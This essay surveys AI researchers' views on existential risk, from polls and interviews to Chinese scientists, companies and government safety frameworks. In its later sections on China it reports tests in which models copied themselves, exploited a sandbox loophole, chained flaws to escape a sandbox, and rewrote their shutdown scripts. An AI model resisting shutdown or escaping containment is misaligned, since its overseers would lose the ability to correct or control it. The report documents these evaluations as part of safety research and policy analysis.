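Without effective altruism, OpenAI would probably still have had some work of this kind, but fewer people ready to do it. Sutskever had the authority to start such a team and had believed for years that the problem was real. But he shared the leadership with someone from Bostrom's institute and drew on a field that the movement had funded. The team's quick disappearance also suggests that one worried founder was not enough to protect it.

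### What surveys have found

Individual cases like these cannot show how common the concern is. The longest series of surveys comes from AI Impacts, a small research group that emerged from the community around MIRI and has received much of its funding from effective altruist donors, including Coefficient Giving. The group surveyed people who had published at leading AI conferences.

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Severin Field (2025) asked which beliefs lay behind people's estimates of existential risk. He emailed 1,090 people, mostly conference authors, and 111 answered. About two-thirds were academics, a sixth worked in industry, and roughly one in eleven was a safety researcher. The ERA Fellowship, a Cambridge training programme in AI safety, paid for the survey, and most of the safety researchers who answered came from that programme.

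| Survey | Answers | Response rate | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, 2016 | 352 | 21% | Median 5% chance that human-level AI turns out "extremely bad" in the long run |
| AI Impacts, 2022 | 738 | 17% | Median 5% chance of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | Median 5% again, or 10% when the question mentioned people's inability to control AI |
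| Field, 2025 | 111 | 10% | 77% say technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks |

Answers to the 2023 survey depended heavily on the wording of the question. Researchers asked about extinction from AI in general gave a median probability of 5 per cent. Those asked only about extinction through an inability to control AI gave a median of 10 per cent, although the narrower outcome cannot be more likely than the general one. Such answers are better evidence that researchers do not dismiss the risk than of how large they think it is. The mean for the general question was 16.2 per cent, much higher than the median, because a minority gave very high figures.

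In Field's survey, 77 per cent of respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43 per cent agreed that people generally overstate those risks. The figures add up to 120 per cent, so at least a fifth of respondents must have agreed with both statements. Someone can take a danger seriously and still find the public discussion of it overblown. The 77 per cent therefore includes people who would side with Mitchell on many points.

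Low response rates are a more basic problem. Only 15 per cent of the researchers AI Impacts invited answered its survey. About 40 per cent of those who answered saw at least a 10 per cent chance of a catastrophic outcome. That is 6 per cent of everyone invited, and the views of the 85 per cent who did not answer are unknown. Worried researchers may be more eager to answer, although some sceptics will also want to. Jordan's claim that researchers do not share the fear is still hard to maintain, because 40 per cent of the 2,778 respondents is more than a thousand published researchers.

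In the AI Impacts surveys, moderate worry was already common among AI researchers before most of effective altruism's money arrived. The median answer was 5 per cent in 2016, when Coefficient Giving had barely begun to fund AI safety, and 5 per cent in 2023, after hundreds of millions of dollars in funding and the release of ChatGPT. The samples and questions changed between surveys, which could hide small shifts. The 2016 respondents could already have encountered the arguments for worry, since Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out in 2014.

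### Familiar terms and unfamiliar ideas

Field found two clusters of belief. Some respondents see AI as a tool that people can control and switch off, while others expect advanced AI to behave as an agent with drives of its own. The first group tended to know less of the vocabulary of AI safety. One such term is "instrumental convergence", which covers Russell's point that a robot can't fetch the coffee once someone has switched it off. Only 21 per cent of all respondents knew the term well or fairly well, and 63 per cent had never heard of it or knew only the name.

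Some of the differences look large. Among people who knew the term "scalable oversight", meaning methods for supervising AI that is more capable than its supervisors, 15 per cent agreed that we can always just turn a badly behaved AI off, compared with 41 per cent of those who did not know it. But the correlation between knowing the term "instrumental convergence" and thinking the risks overstated was only −0.23, so familiarity with that term accounts for about 5 per cent (the square of −0.23) of the variation in people's answers.

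Safety researchers also account for part of the pattern, since they know the terms and hold the beliefs as part of their job. About 25 respondents knew "scalable oversight", and about four of them (15 per cent) agreed about the off switch. If eight of the 25 were safety researchers and none of those eight agreed, then four of the other 17 did, which is 24 per cent. The gap with everyone else would shrink from 26 points to 17.

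Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity than from real disagreement. LeCun, Ng and Mitchell are counterexamples, though a few famous people are weak evidence about the average researcher. One result in his own survey also counts against unfamiliarity with the vocabulary as the explanation, since 51 per cent of respondents agreed that advanced AI would develop drives towards self-preservation and control, even though most did not know the term for this idea. They may have worked it out, absorbed it from science fiction or heard it from Hinton on the news, without needing the specialist literature.

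### Researchers on AI that does AI research

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) invited 182 researchers and interviewed 25 of them for 40 to 60 minutes each in August and September 2025. Seven worked at leading American AI companies, four used to, nine were academics, and the others came from elsewhere in industry or from non-profits. Krueger is the David Krueger who had studied under Bengio in Montreal.

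The sample is more useful for understanding people's reasons than for estimating how common their opinions are. The team found 15 participants through relevant papers and workshops, and ten through recommendations and contacts at MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers that also funded the study. People who have written about self-improving AI, or whose friends think they have interesting views on it, will take it more seriously than most.

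Seventeen participants described much the same path, in which AI first makes human programmers faster, then handles parts of a research project while people set the direction, and finally runs whole projects. Company researchers mostly expected steady improvement to be enough to get there, while academics more often saw major obstacles. A shortage of computing power came up in eleven transcripts and a shortage of data in five.

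Fifteen people distinguished running experiments from knowing which ones are worth running, and many thought AI would find the second harder. One doctoral student said that most research ideas are mediocre and a few matter enormously. Even experts with decades of experience struggle to spot the good ones, and models tend to learn what is typical in their data. This is a serious objection to predictions of a sudden intelligence explosion, including Good's 1965 argument. It is a weaker objection to predictions of rapid progress, because a company that can test a thousand ideas cheaply doesn't need to pick the right one in advance.

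Twenty of the 25 interviewees named automated AI research among the most severe and urgent AI risks. The most common reason, raised in 18 interviews, was that it would speed up every other danger. Seventeen feared that rules and institutions would fall behind, and six worried about a single company or country gaining too much power. Sixteen had technical doubts about explosive growth, including many of those who were worried. Only two clearly rejected the idea that AI could improve itself recursively.

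Of the 20 participants who gave a clear answer about public access, half thought companies would keep such systems for themselves, and a fifth expected them to sell access. One estimated that $100,000 of computing might do the work of researchers paid $1 million, which would make the systems too valuable to rent out. Others answered that companies need revenue to satisfy investors. If companies do keep the systems for themselves, the kind of evidence that changed Bengio's mind in 2022 and 2023 would be visible mainly to employees, whose freedom to speak is limited.

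Participants also disagreed about "red lines", thresholds that would trigger a strong response from companies or governments. Several thought that a precise threshold, such as a test score, is easy to check but may miss the real danger, while a broad one, such as "autonomous self-improvement", is hard to enforce. Almost all participants favoured making companies disclose more.

Field and colleagues found the sharpest contrast between companies and universities. Company researchers discussed self-improving AI regularly, and their leaders encouraged it. One academic said that raising it at a university could get a person "derided for being a bit of a crackpot", and a professor described scepticism as part of academic culture. People inside the companies said they had seen many confident predictions of failure turn out wrong. But believers are more likely to join these companies, and the companies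 profit when investors expect great things.

This partly supports Jordan, who said such talk was commonplace in Silicon Valley. But he was wrong to leave out researchers, since all the current company employees in the study were research scientists. It also complicates the idea that university scientists are the natural source of warnings. On this evidence, a professor without Bengio's standing might have kept quiet to protect their career, and a movement that offered grants, companionship and an audience would have made it easier to speak.

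The study identifies one participant as being from China, a professor at a university there, who reported that people on the social network Weibo did not believe in an intelligence explosion or thought it was years away. The professor called Chinese AI companies "very application oriented" and more interested in making money than in building something that takes over the world. The professor was more worried than the people around them, and expected human researchers to become the bottleneck and companies to remove those researchers "by all means".

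Participants with experience of Germany and Britain described similar doubts there, and a doctoral student in a neighbouring science contrasted them with Silicon Valley's "completely different mindset". Field and colleagues rightly call these comparisons speculative. Even so, British scepticism is hard to explain by a lack of contact with effective altruism, which began in Britain and has long been active there. Distance from the companies that build the most advanced models might explain it better.

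### Whether hearing the argument changes minds

Surveys taken at one moment cannot show whether familiarity with AI risk leads to concern or the reverse. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026), a Harvard study, comes closer because it matched answers given before and after the event by 89 of the roughly 180 people present. At the event, on 11 March 2026, MIRI president Nate Soares gave a 13-minute talk on why superintelligence would probably kill everyone. Harvard physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him for about 35 minutes, and the audience joined in at the end.

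The average estimated chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment rose from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent. The change depended on how much people already knew.

| Earlier familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
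| Expert, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

The event seems to have persuaded some newcomers, at least for the evening. The ten experts hardly changed their views, and the drop among them comes from two people. The results call for caution because the speaker co-wrote the study, there was no comparison group, and nobody checked whether the changes lasted. Forty people answered only the first survey, and if the unconvinced were more likely to skip the second, the real effect was smaller. Only eight of the 89 were academic researchers of any kind, and the audience had chosen to attend a talk about a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

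In June 2023 Bengio and Tegmark debated LeCun and Mitchell in Toronto on whether AI research poses an existential threat. About two-thirds of the audience thought so beforehand, and support for the sceptics had risen by a few percentage points by the end.

AI researchers' own views seem harder to change in either direction. Field randomly gave each respondent one of four short texts: a passage by Russell, Joy's 2000 essay, a dramatic forecast by Aschenbrenner, or a news article that did not mention extinction. Respondents liked Russell's passage best, but none of the texts clearly changed their beliefs. With fewer than 30 people per text, the experiment could have missed a modest effect.

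Effective altruism paid for much of the literature on AI risk and for many of the courses and fellowships through which young researchers discover it. If researchers usually become concerned by learning the arguments, fewer would be worried today without the movement, even if the most famous ones had spoken out anyway.

If concern usually comes first, as it did for Bengio in 2023, the survey's correlation is weak evidence about the movement's influence. Without effective altruism, people like him would have been just as frightened but would have had less to read about the risk.

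Working close to the most advanced models could also produce both the concern and the familiarity. That would fit the gap between companies and universities, and it would mean that progress in AI was bound to create worried researchers eventually. But effective altruists helped staff the early safety teams at OpenAI and Anthropic, so researchers who joined either company were exposed at the same time to the most advanced models and to colleagues who believed strongly in the risk.

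## What Chinese scientists and company leaders have said

Some of China's most senior AI scientists have warned publicly, both in China and abroad, that people could lose control of AI. Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University, China's only Turing Award winner, told the 2024 World AI Conference in Shanghai that people had found a way to create a new species far more powerful than themselves. "If we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated," he said. He was worried about both loss of control and misuse, since he thought the destruction could come from the nature of the computer or from malicious people. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) dates such worries among Chinese technical experts to the late 2010s or earlier.

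The best-known remarks from people at Chinese AI companies are mostly about subjects such as jobs, chips and who will own the technology, rather than catastrophic risk. DeepSeek, the Hangzhou company whose cheap and capable models made it famous in January 2025, became a partial exception in December 2026.

### Eight scientists

| Scientist | Position | On loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| Andrew Yao | Tsinghua University | Convenes the International Dialogues on AI Safety; Shanghai speech, 2024 |
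| Zeng Yi | Chinese Academy of Sciences | Beijing AI Principles, 2019; UN Security Council briefing, 2023 |
| Zhang Ya-Qin | Tsinghua University | Extinction statement, 2023; adviser to the International AI Safety Report |
| Xue Lan | Tsinghua University | Chaired the body behind the 2021 government ethics norms; joint statements |
| Zhang Hongjiang | Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, founding chairman | Joint statement at the first International Dialogue, October 2023 |
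| Huang Tiejun | Peking University and the Beijing Academy | Paper on the risks of AGI, 2021 |
| Gao Wen | Peking University and Peng Cheng Laboratory | The same paper |
| Zhou Bowen | Shanghai AI Laboratory, director | "45-degree law", 2024 |

A signature on a joint statement is weaker evidence of a person's views than a speech or a paper, for the same reasons as with the Western letters. Yao and Zeng have said the most in their own words.

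Zeng, who works on brain-inspired AI, helped write the Beijing AI Principles of May 2019, which encouraged research on the risks of AGI and superintelligence. He signed the extinction statement, and in 2023 he told the UN Security Council that AI carried a risk of human extinction because nobody had found a way to stop it from exploiting human weaknesses. Hinton has made a similar point about manipulation. Zeng also runs a Beijing institute that appears to test Chinese models for safety.

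Xue is a public policy scholar who chaired a committee advising the science ministry. In 2021, a year before ChatGPT was released, the committee published ethical norms for AI, including a call to keep AI always under human control. He later led the drafting of a paper that treats AI safety as a global public good, meaning that it benefits every country, including those that didn't help pay for it.

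Zhou's 45-degree law is that developers should keep AI systems close to the diagonal of a graph with capability on one axis and safety on the other, so that the two rise together. He thinks the field is far below the line, with capability well ahead of safety, and that this is acceptable only briefly. He also warns against going far above the line, because excessive caution would hold back development. The law is easy to remember, and it is politically convenient because it presents safety and growth as goals to pursue together. But neither axis has a unit, so nobody can measure how far below the line a company is or tell when it has been there too long.

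Researchers at Zhou's laboratory warned in 2025 that systems such as DeepSeek's V3 and R1 might copy their own code onto other machines without human oversight, according to DIGITIMES. In December 2024 a team at Fudan University in Shanghai had reported that two freely downloadable models, one from Meta and one from Alibaba, made working copies of themselves in 50 and 90 per cent of trials, respectively. The team had told the models to copy themselves and given them the tools, so it tested whether they could do so, not whether they would do so without being told.

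Three of the eight had senior jobs at Chinese technology companies before they spoke about catastrophic AI risk. Zhang Ya-Qin was president of Baidu until 2019, Zhang Hongjiang ran the software company Kingsoft, and Zhou headed AI at the retailer JD.com. Like Hinton, they warned about AI after leaving, but they had left for other reasons, years before the alarm of 2023.

### A 2021 paper and the books behind it

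Huang and Gao published their paper with five colleagues in the journal of the Chinese Academy of Engineering. Its English title is "Technical Countermeasures for Security Risks of Artificial General Intelligence". Gao had lectured the Politburo, the Communist Party's leadership, on AI in 2018.

The paper gives three sources of danger from AGI. People may be unable to interpret the model, its algorithms and hardware may be unreliable, and it may develop an autonomous consciousness that people cannot control. Huang, Gao and their colleagues propose judging a system by its ability, motivation and behaviour. They recommend that researchers building AGI make their models interpretable and tightly constrain the system's basic values. Once it is in use, they recommend guarding against human misuse, selecting the system's motivations and giving it human values.

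The first two dangers are familiar from ordinary engineering, but the third is loss of control. It rests on the questionable assumption that a machine must be conscious to resist human control. Russell's coffee robot resists its off switch without being conscious. A reader who thinks machines cannot be conscious might wrongly conclude from the Chinese paper that there was nothing to fear.

The paper draws on Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, which had been available in Chinese since 2015. Bostrom divided the ways of making a superintelligence safe into limiting what it can do and choosing its goals, and he called the second "motivation selection". The Chinese researchers recommend the same thing under almost the same name. Their paper, which was one of the earliest substantial treatments of loss of control by scientists of this rank in China and possibly the first, therefore partly applied ideas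 from a book written at Oxford.

Russell's *Human Compatible* came out in Chinese in 2020. In June 2023, he and Hinton both spoke directly to Chinese researchers at the Beijing Academy's annual conference. Russell talked with Yao, and Hinton gave his lecture on the two paths to intelligence by video, about two weeks after giving it in Cambridge. In it, he presented the full technical argument behind his decision to leave Google. Zhang Hongjiang also questioned Sam Altman of OpenAI at the conference.

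### Independent concern or imported ideas

Singer and colleagues describe the Chinese case in two somewhat inconsistent ways. They write of ideas "organically developing" inside China that later joined an international movement, but they also treat China as an example of how ideas from elsewhere can spread into a different political system.

The second description has more support on the content of the ideas. Huang and Gao drew on Bostrom, and Yao's joint statements came out of meetings with Bengio and Russell. At least five of the eight scientists studied or worked for years in the United States. Yao taught at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and Princeton before moving to Tsinghua in 2004. None of the statements described so far contains an argument as distinctive as Hinton's comparison of digital and analog computers. Such an argument would suggest that a scientist had reached the same worry independently.

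But people can borrow an argument and still believe it themselves. Russell took points from Omohundro and Yudkowsky, and few people would say his concern was therefore not his own. Yao had nothing obvious to gain by telling a conference in Shanghai, held to promote the industry, that humanity might be eliminated. He was 77 and already among the most honoured computer scientists in China, with a public letter of praise from President Xi Jinping.

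Chinese interest in controlling AI also comes partly from within China. After Gao's lecture to the Politburo in 2018, Xi called for AI to be safe, reliable and controllable. In 2019, Fu Ying, a former vice-minister of foreign affairs who is now at Tsinghua, led work on a set of principles with similar wording. Officials who use the word "controllable" may mean state control over companies and information, rather than preventing AI from escaping all human control. Still, scientists who wanted to discuss that risk could use language the government was already using.

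Ideas about AI risk reached Chinese scientists through people with varying ties to effective altruism. Bostrom's book came from outside the movement but close to it, while Russell, Hinton and Bengio had become worried in the ways already described. Some organisers of AI safety discussions were closer to the movement. The American non-profit FAR.AI, which Coefficient Giving has funded, helped to run the first International Dialogue. Brian Tse, who had been affiliated with an AI governance centre at Bostrom's Oxford institute, founded Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that convenes discussions of AI safety. Effective altruism has had less presence in China than in Britain or America, but China's leading scientists were not cut off from it. Their views therefore cannot show what AI researchers would have believed if the movement had never existed.

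### The China AI Safety and Development Association

The scientists' most visible achievement is an organisation. At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, China signed a declaration on possible catastrophic harm from frontier AI. After the summit, Britain and the United States set up government institutes to test advanced models. Chinese experts then began to want a similar institute, according to Singer and colleagues.

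At the Beijing Academy's conference in June 2024, Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute raised the idea on a panel, and several Chinese participants responded enthusiastically. The next month, the Communist Party's leadership included a system for supervising AI safety among its goals for the next five years. It did not specify which risks it meant, and the official explanation mentioned employment, privacy and international norms. Rival groups in Beijing and Shanghai started their own institutes, and some put up websites that presented them as China's national body. In September, Zeng showed a slide at the United Nations with the name of a Chinese network on it.

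The China AI Safety and Development Association finally appeared in February 2025, at a side event of the Paris AI summit. Its Chinese name puts development before safety. It has no large staff of its own and links existing bodies, including Tsinghua, the Beijing Academy, Zhou's Shanghai laboratory and research groups under the industry ministry. Its listed address and telephone number are at Tsinghua. Some of its members test models, but the association mostly represents China in talks with foreign institutes.

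Singer and colleagues, who interviewed dozens of people, think the experts behind the association are genuinely concerned about catastrophe. They suspect the government backed it largely because it wanted a seat in international discussions. Their reading seems sensible. France and India had announced counterparts the month before without mentioning that advanced AI might be hard to control, so the Chinese founders did not need to raise the subject to be admitted to those discussions. But the government gives up very little by backing a body that speaks abroad and leaves domestic companies alone.

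### Liang Wenfeng and the leaked transcript

Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder and chief executive, rarely gives interviews. The fullest recent record of his views is a 42-page transcript of a meeting with investors on 20 May 2026, which spread online in July. 姚 (2026), in *这份42页的PDF，确实很“梁文锋”*, found no public recording and no confirmation from DeepSeek. Software had transcribed nearly four hours of audio without separating the speakers, so some words may be wrong and some may have been spoken by investors. 李 and 温 (2026), in *7300字干货版丨梁文锋3小时44分钟闭门会聊了什么？*, also obtained the transcript, and an institutional investor in DeepSeek told them it was genuine.

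Liang used the word "restraint" throughout the transcript to describe how DeepSeek does business, not to propose building AGI more slowly. He said that AI was so large that any company that tried to keep all the profit would eventually be cast aside, and that restraint raised DeepSeek's chance of achieving AGI. In practice, this means charging enough to recover the cost of new hardware in about ten months, although he thought customers would use almost as much at twice the price. It also means giving the models away and not chasing users. *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng’s surprising philosophy revealed in leak* (Feng, 2026) reports that he puts the ultimate goal ahead of short-term gains.

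ifeng's *梁文锋四小时投资人会议上都说了什么？* (2026), a collection of 52 of Liang's remarks in wording that may differ slightly from the original, sets out his technical plan as a series of steps. The 2025 step was chain-of-thought reasoning, and the 2026 step is agents. Next comes continual learning, in which a model keeps learning from its work as an employee does. After that Liang expects a "gradual singularity", where models can do everything people can, including developing better models, a prospect that worries many of the researchers in the previous section. He wants DeepSeek's next model to be useful to its own developers first, because he considers that the fastest way to AGI.

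Liang is describing recursive self-improvement, and he presents it as a goal for his company. He expects the change to be gradual, which would leave more time to correct mistakes than the intelligence explosion Good described. His remarks are good evidence of what he is trying to build, but it would be unfair to infer from them that he has no fears. People who ask investors for money talk about prospects, and Western founders who have signed warnings about extinction also promise their investors great things.

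DeepSeek suspended its second funding round after posts about Liang's leaked comments on the company's dependence on Nvidia chips and how far China trails the American leaders, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *DeepSeek pauses fundraising after founder's leaked comments go viral*.

Liang also co-wrote a recent DeepSeek paper that comes closer to a warning. Thorbecke (2026), in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*, cites its description of agents' behaviour as potentially "untrustworthy". An engineer might use that word for an agent that deletes the wrong files, and the remedy would be to run it in a sealed environment. Calling agents untrustworthy in this sense is at most an admission of misalignment. Someone who fears loss of control must also believe that the sealed environment may fail and that people may be unable to recover.

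### What DeepSeek's engineers worry about

Liu Shengyu writes kernels for DeepSeek. Kernels are small programs that carry out a model's arithmetic efficiently on a particular chip. In September 2026, after the company released its V4.1-Flash model, he published a long post on his personal WeChat account. The post passed 100,000 views in two days, and Zhang (2026) translates much of it in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*.

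Liu expected AI to write kernels as well as he did within six months to a year, and he mourned the loss of a craft he had spent years perfecting. Yicai Global's *Key DeepSeek Engineer Sees AI Surpassing His Coding Skills Within a Year* reports that he did not expect to be unemployed, but thought he might have to change jobs and become a sort of pilot for agents. He thought that if he slowed down or sabotaged the training of a model, other companies' models would end his career anyway. He wrote that "when everyone is this fixated on destroying themselves," he had no choice but to join the arms race.

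In the post, that line is about programmers destroying their own jobs, though out of context it could be mistaken for a warning about extinction. Liu also worried about who would own AI. He saw two possible futures: communism, with plenty for everyone, and the world of the video game *Cyberpunk 2077*, where a few companies control the best AI and everyone else has only a weak version. He broke off his description of the first because he was afraid the censors would remove the post. He compared Anthropic having permanent control of the most advanced AI to Hitler getting the atomic bomb before the Allies.

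The comparison attracted most of the attention. 박, of the Korean news site iNews24, reports that Liu wrote again on 15 September to say that attacking Anthropic had not been the point and that the views were his own. According to Zhang, Chinese readers mostly supported Liu, and some dismissed the warnings of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as alarmism.

Like many Western researchers who do fear loss of control, Liu nevertheless thinks that stopping alone would achieve nothing. They disagree about what the race leads to, and so about what to do about it. Giving everybody the weights is a solution if the danger is that a few companies will own superhuman AI, but it makes things worse if the danger is that nobody can control it, because no one can recall the weights.

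Ten months earlier, a more senior colleague, the DeepSeek researcher Chen Deli, had also warned about jobs. At a state-run internet conference in Wuzhen in November 2025, he said he was optimistic about the technology but pessimistic about its effect on society. He thought AI might take over most human work within ten to twenty years, and that technology companies should act as society's defenders.

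### Huawei, Alibaba, Tencent and others

In autumn 2026, Eric Xu, one of Huawei's rotating chairmen, responded to the American warnings by wondering whether Chinese AI was advanced enough to encounter the "type of risk" that American companies were debating. He said Chinese developers "may need to speed up their pace" until they could feel the risks too, though he acknowledged a need for balance. Thorbecke, who quotes him from a Reuters report, thinks speeding up is the wrong answer. It is also an odd response to a danger that might be irreversible.

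Xu's factual point is also out of date, because Chinese models can already get round restrictions, though they may be less capable than the best American ones. Frontier Security, an American firm, found that Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, had exploited a loophole in a sandbox during a cybersecurity test. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) describes what is apparently the same incident, which took place in August in a sandbox belonging to Britain's AI Security Institute.

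Other executives have talked about superhuman AI mainly as an ambition. Eddie Wu, Alibaba's chief executive, told the company's annual conference in September 2025 that AGI was only a starting point and that the goal was superintelligence able to improve itself. Alibaba's founder, Jack Ma, told Elon Musk onstage in Shanghai in 2019 that he did not regard AI as a threat. Tencent's chief executive, Pony Ma, proposed in 2018 that AI should be available, reliable, comprehensible and controllable. These principles are closer to the scientists' concern, but a company could also apply them to ordinary software, such as a payment system.

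Chinese companies have also made safety promises. Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, was the only Chinese company among the 16 that signed commitments at the Seoul AI summit in May 2024. The signers agreed to publish thresholds for intolerable risk, and not to develop a model if they could not keep its risks below them. In December 2024, DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu, Zhipu, Huawei and others signed a Chinese pledge on AI safety. China Media Project warns Western readers not to assume that these companies share their fears. The pledge's word for safety, *anquan*, also means security, so it can cover a runaway superintelligence, a data leak or a chatbot that discusses forbidden politics.

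### DeepSeek's policy of December 2026

DeepSeek was much more specific on 3 December 2026, in a 12-page summary of how it manages "systemic risk". *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* (刘, 2026) lists the summary's four subjects: cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. DeepSeek also distinguishes a model's ability to deceive from its inclination to do so, a distinction the Fudan experiment left unresolved.

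The company will sort each new model into one of three tiers in every risk area:

| Tier | Capability in that area | Condition for releasing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Passes the relevant safety tests |
| L2 | At least equal to that model, but below the frontier | Extra analysis, safeguards and approval by an ethics committee |
| L3 | At or above the frontier | Also a documented margin of safety |

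The committee has at least seven members from management and the safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams. *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (程, 2026) reports that DeepSeek will abandon a release if it judges the remaining risk unacceptable.

The scheme's weak point is that its lowest tier is defined relative to models already released. If a rival released a dangerous model, DeepSeek could put anything slightly less capable into L1. This has some logic, because a second dangerous model adds less risk than the first. But if every company reasoned this way, each release would make the next one easier to justify.

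DeepSeek had also commissioned Concordia AI to evaluate a version of its V4-Pro model, and Concordia published the results on 25 November. According to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026), the model tried to rewrite its shutdown script in 40 per cent of tests without the provider's filters and in 12 per cent with them. The higher figure matters more for a company that gives its models away, since anyone who downloads the weights can run them without filters. DeepSeek now says it will run tests without filters on every model it plans to release.

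A company's policy is weaker evidence of what its leaders believe than a speech. The four risks in DeepSeek's policy are the same four that the European Union's code of practice lists for developers of the most capable models to assess, and its description of loss of control closely follows the European one. Lawyers may have written much of the policy to satisfy regulators abroad. But a company that cared only about compliance would have had little reason to let an outside group publish the awkward result about shutdown scripts a week earlier.

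Within days, MiniMax, another Chinese developer, disclosed that its new M4 model could chain software flaws together to escape a sandbox and attack the company's own infrastructure (Ma, 2026, *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters*). MiniMax strengthened its defences and left some abilities out of the public version, reserving them for selected research institutions in China. Restricting who can use a capability mainly guards against misuse by people, although MiniMax had found that the model itself could break out.

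### Nine results out of 857

These disclosures were a change from the companies' earlier habits. The Californian research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies had released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. The nine were Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai, MiniMax and StepFun. For each release, the researchers looked for a published safety result that they could match to that particular model. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026), which passes on a Reuters report, gives the outcome:

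| | Releases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Matched safety result at or before launch | 9 | 1.1% |
| Matched safety result at any time | 31 | 3.6% |
| No safety disclosure found | 813 | 94.9% |

The remaining 13 releases seem to have had some safety disclosure that the researchers could not match to a result for the model.

The count measures only what companies published, and they may have tested models privately. Since 2023, Chinese rules have required providers of public chatbots to assess them, mainly for politically sensitive content. Counting releases also gives a small variant of an old model the same weight as a new flagship, so a company that tested its most capable model thoroughly and then released twenty small versions of it would score badly. The period also includes several years when the models could do little harm. The figure for 2026 flagships alone would be more informative,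 as would the same count for American companies.

Even with those allowances, nine is very few, which supports the view that Chinese companies rarely discussed the dangers of particular models in public before late 2026. The count is weak evidence of what their leaders privately believed, because a safety result can be about rude answers or bomb recipes rather than loss of control.

### The government's own warnings

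Chinese officials have been more explicit than most of the executives. A safety framework issued in September 2024 under the guidance of the country's internet regulator said it could not be ruled out that future AI might obtain resources by itself, replicate, become self-aware and compete with people for control. According to The Straits Times, the 2025 version added that a sudden leap in intelligence might come first, and it made preventing loss of control a principle. An expert commentary on the regulator's website said the principle was about threats to human survival.

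AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0, released in September 2026, treats part of this as already under way. Thorbecke quotes its warning that AI has shown a "self-accelerating trend", and that people should be vigilant about whether this could exceed human control. The government also released an English version, so it wanted foreigners to read it, but there are signs that the concern is not just for show. In May 2026 Chinese regulators issued guidelines telling developers to improve their ability to detect, block and recover from bad behaviour by agents, and to leave final decisions with users. Xi said in Shanghai in July that AI should "always remain under human control".

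Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, argues that the ambiguous term "AI safety" in Chinese policy documents has started to include international concerns, especially about existential risk. China Media Project doubts that Chinese and Western views are converging, but the passages on machines competing with people for control support Sheehan's argument, at least for the frameworks.

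The Chinese government's own safety frameworks include loss of control as a concern, but officials have not embraced the Western campaign about it. Beijing has dismissed some American warnings as "fearmongering" intended to hold China back. On 13 September 2026 the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, presented the threat as foreign, writing that advanced models from Anthropic and OpenAI could seriously endanger China's critical infrastructure. A Chinese executive who spoke about loss of control would therefore be repeating an official concern, but calling for a slowdown would mean siding with Anthropic.

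## Explanations for the difference in Chinese companies

The closest Chinese counterparts to Hinton, Bengio and Russell are senior scientists such as Andrew Yao and Zeng Yi, who have warned of much the same danger. Comparing the three with the people who run Chinese AI companies is unfair, because Bengio and Russell work at universities and Hinton gave his warning as he left Google. The table groups people by country and by where they worked when they spoke.

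| | West | China |
|---|---|---|
| University or public institute | Bengio and Russell fear loss of control; Mitchell is sceptical | Yao and Zeng fear loss of control; Gao Wen puts development first |
| Company | Sutskever at OpenAI and Amodei at Anthropic warned of the danger; LeCun, while at Meta, did not | Leaders and engineers talk mostly about growth, jobs and ownership; DeepSeek now lists loss of control as a risk |

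The university row looks similar in both countries. Gao told a forum in Hong Kong on 2 December 2026 that "development is paramount" and that rules should make AI trustworthy without holding it back (Faisal, 2026, *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research*). He opposes slowing down even though he co-wrote the 2021 Chinese paper on the dangers of AGI and so knows the argument. By contrast, a senior Chinese legal scholar has proposed that the central government should be able to pause AI systems that pose existential risks, according to the newsletter AI Safety in China.

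The countries differ at the company level. On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic published an essay calling on leading laboratories to slow down. Elon Musk agreed within hours, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would take similar steps, according to Global Times' *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* (2026). Anthropic also mentioned existential dangers in the prospectus for its stock market flotation, Thorbecke notes. No head of a large Chinese AI company seems to have done anything similar.

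People at Western companies disagree about the risk, though. Most of the warnings come from current and former staff of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, while LeCun at Meta and Jensen Huang at Nvidia have dismissed them. A good explanation of why so few warnings come from Alibaba should therefore also explain why so few come from Meta.

### Weaker models

Eric Xu of Huawei doubted that Chinese developers can feel the risks yet, because American companies have so much computing power that perhaps only they know how advanced their models are (Reuters, *Huawei's Xu says Chinese AI not powerful enough yet*, 2026). Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab partly agrees, saying that people at American labs "may see more dangerous things" (Stan, *‘Speed up their pace’*, 2026). Stronger models alarmed Hinton and Bengio, so weaker ones might well cause less alarm.

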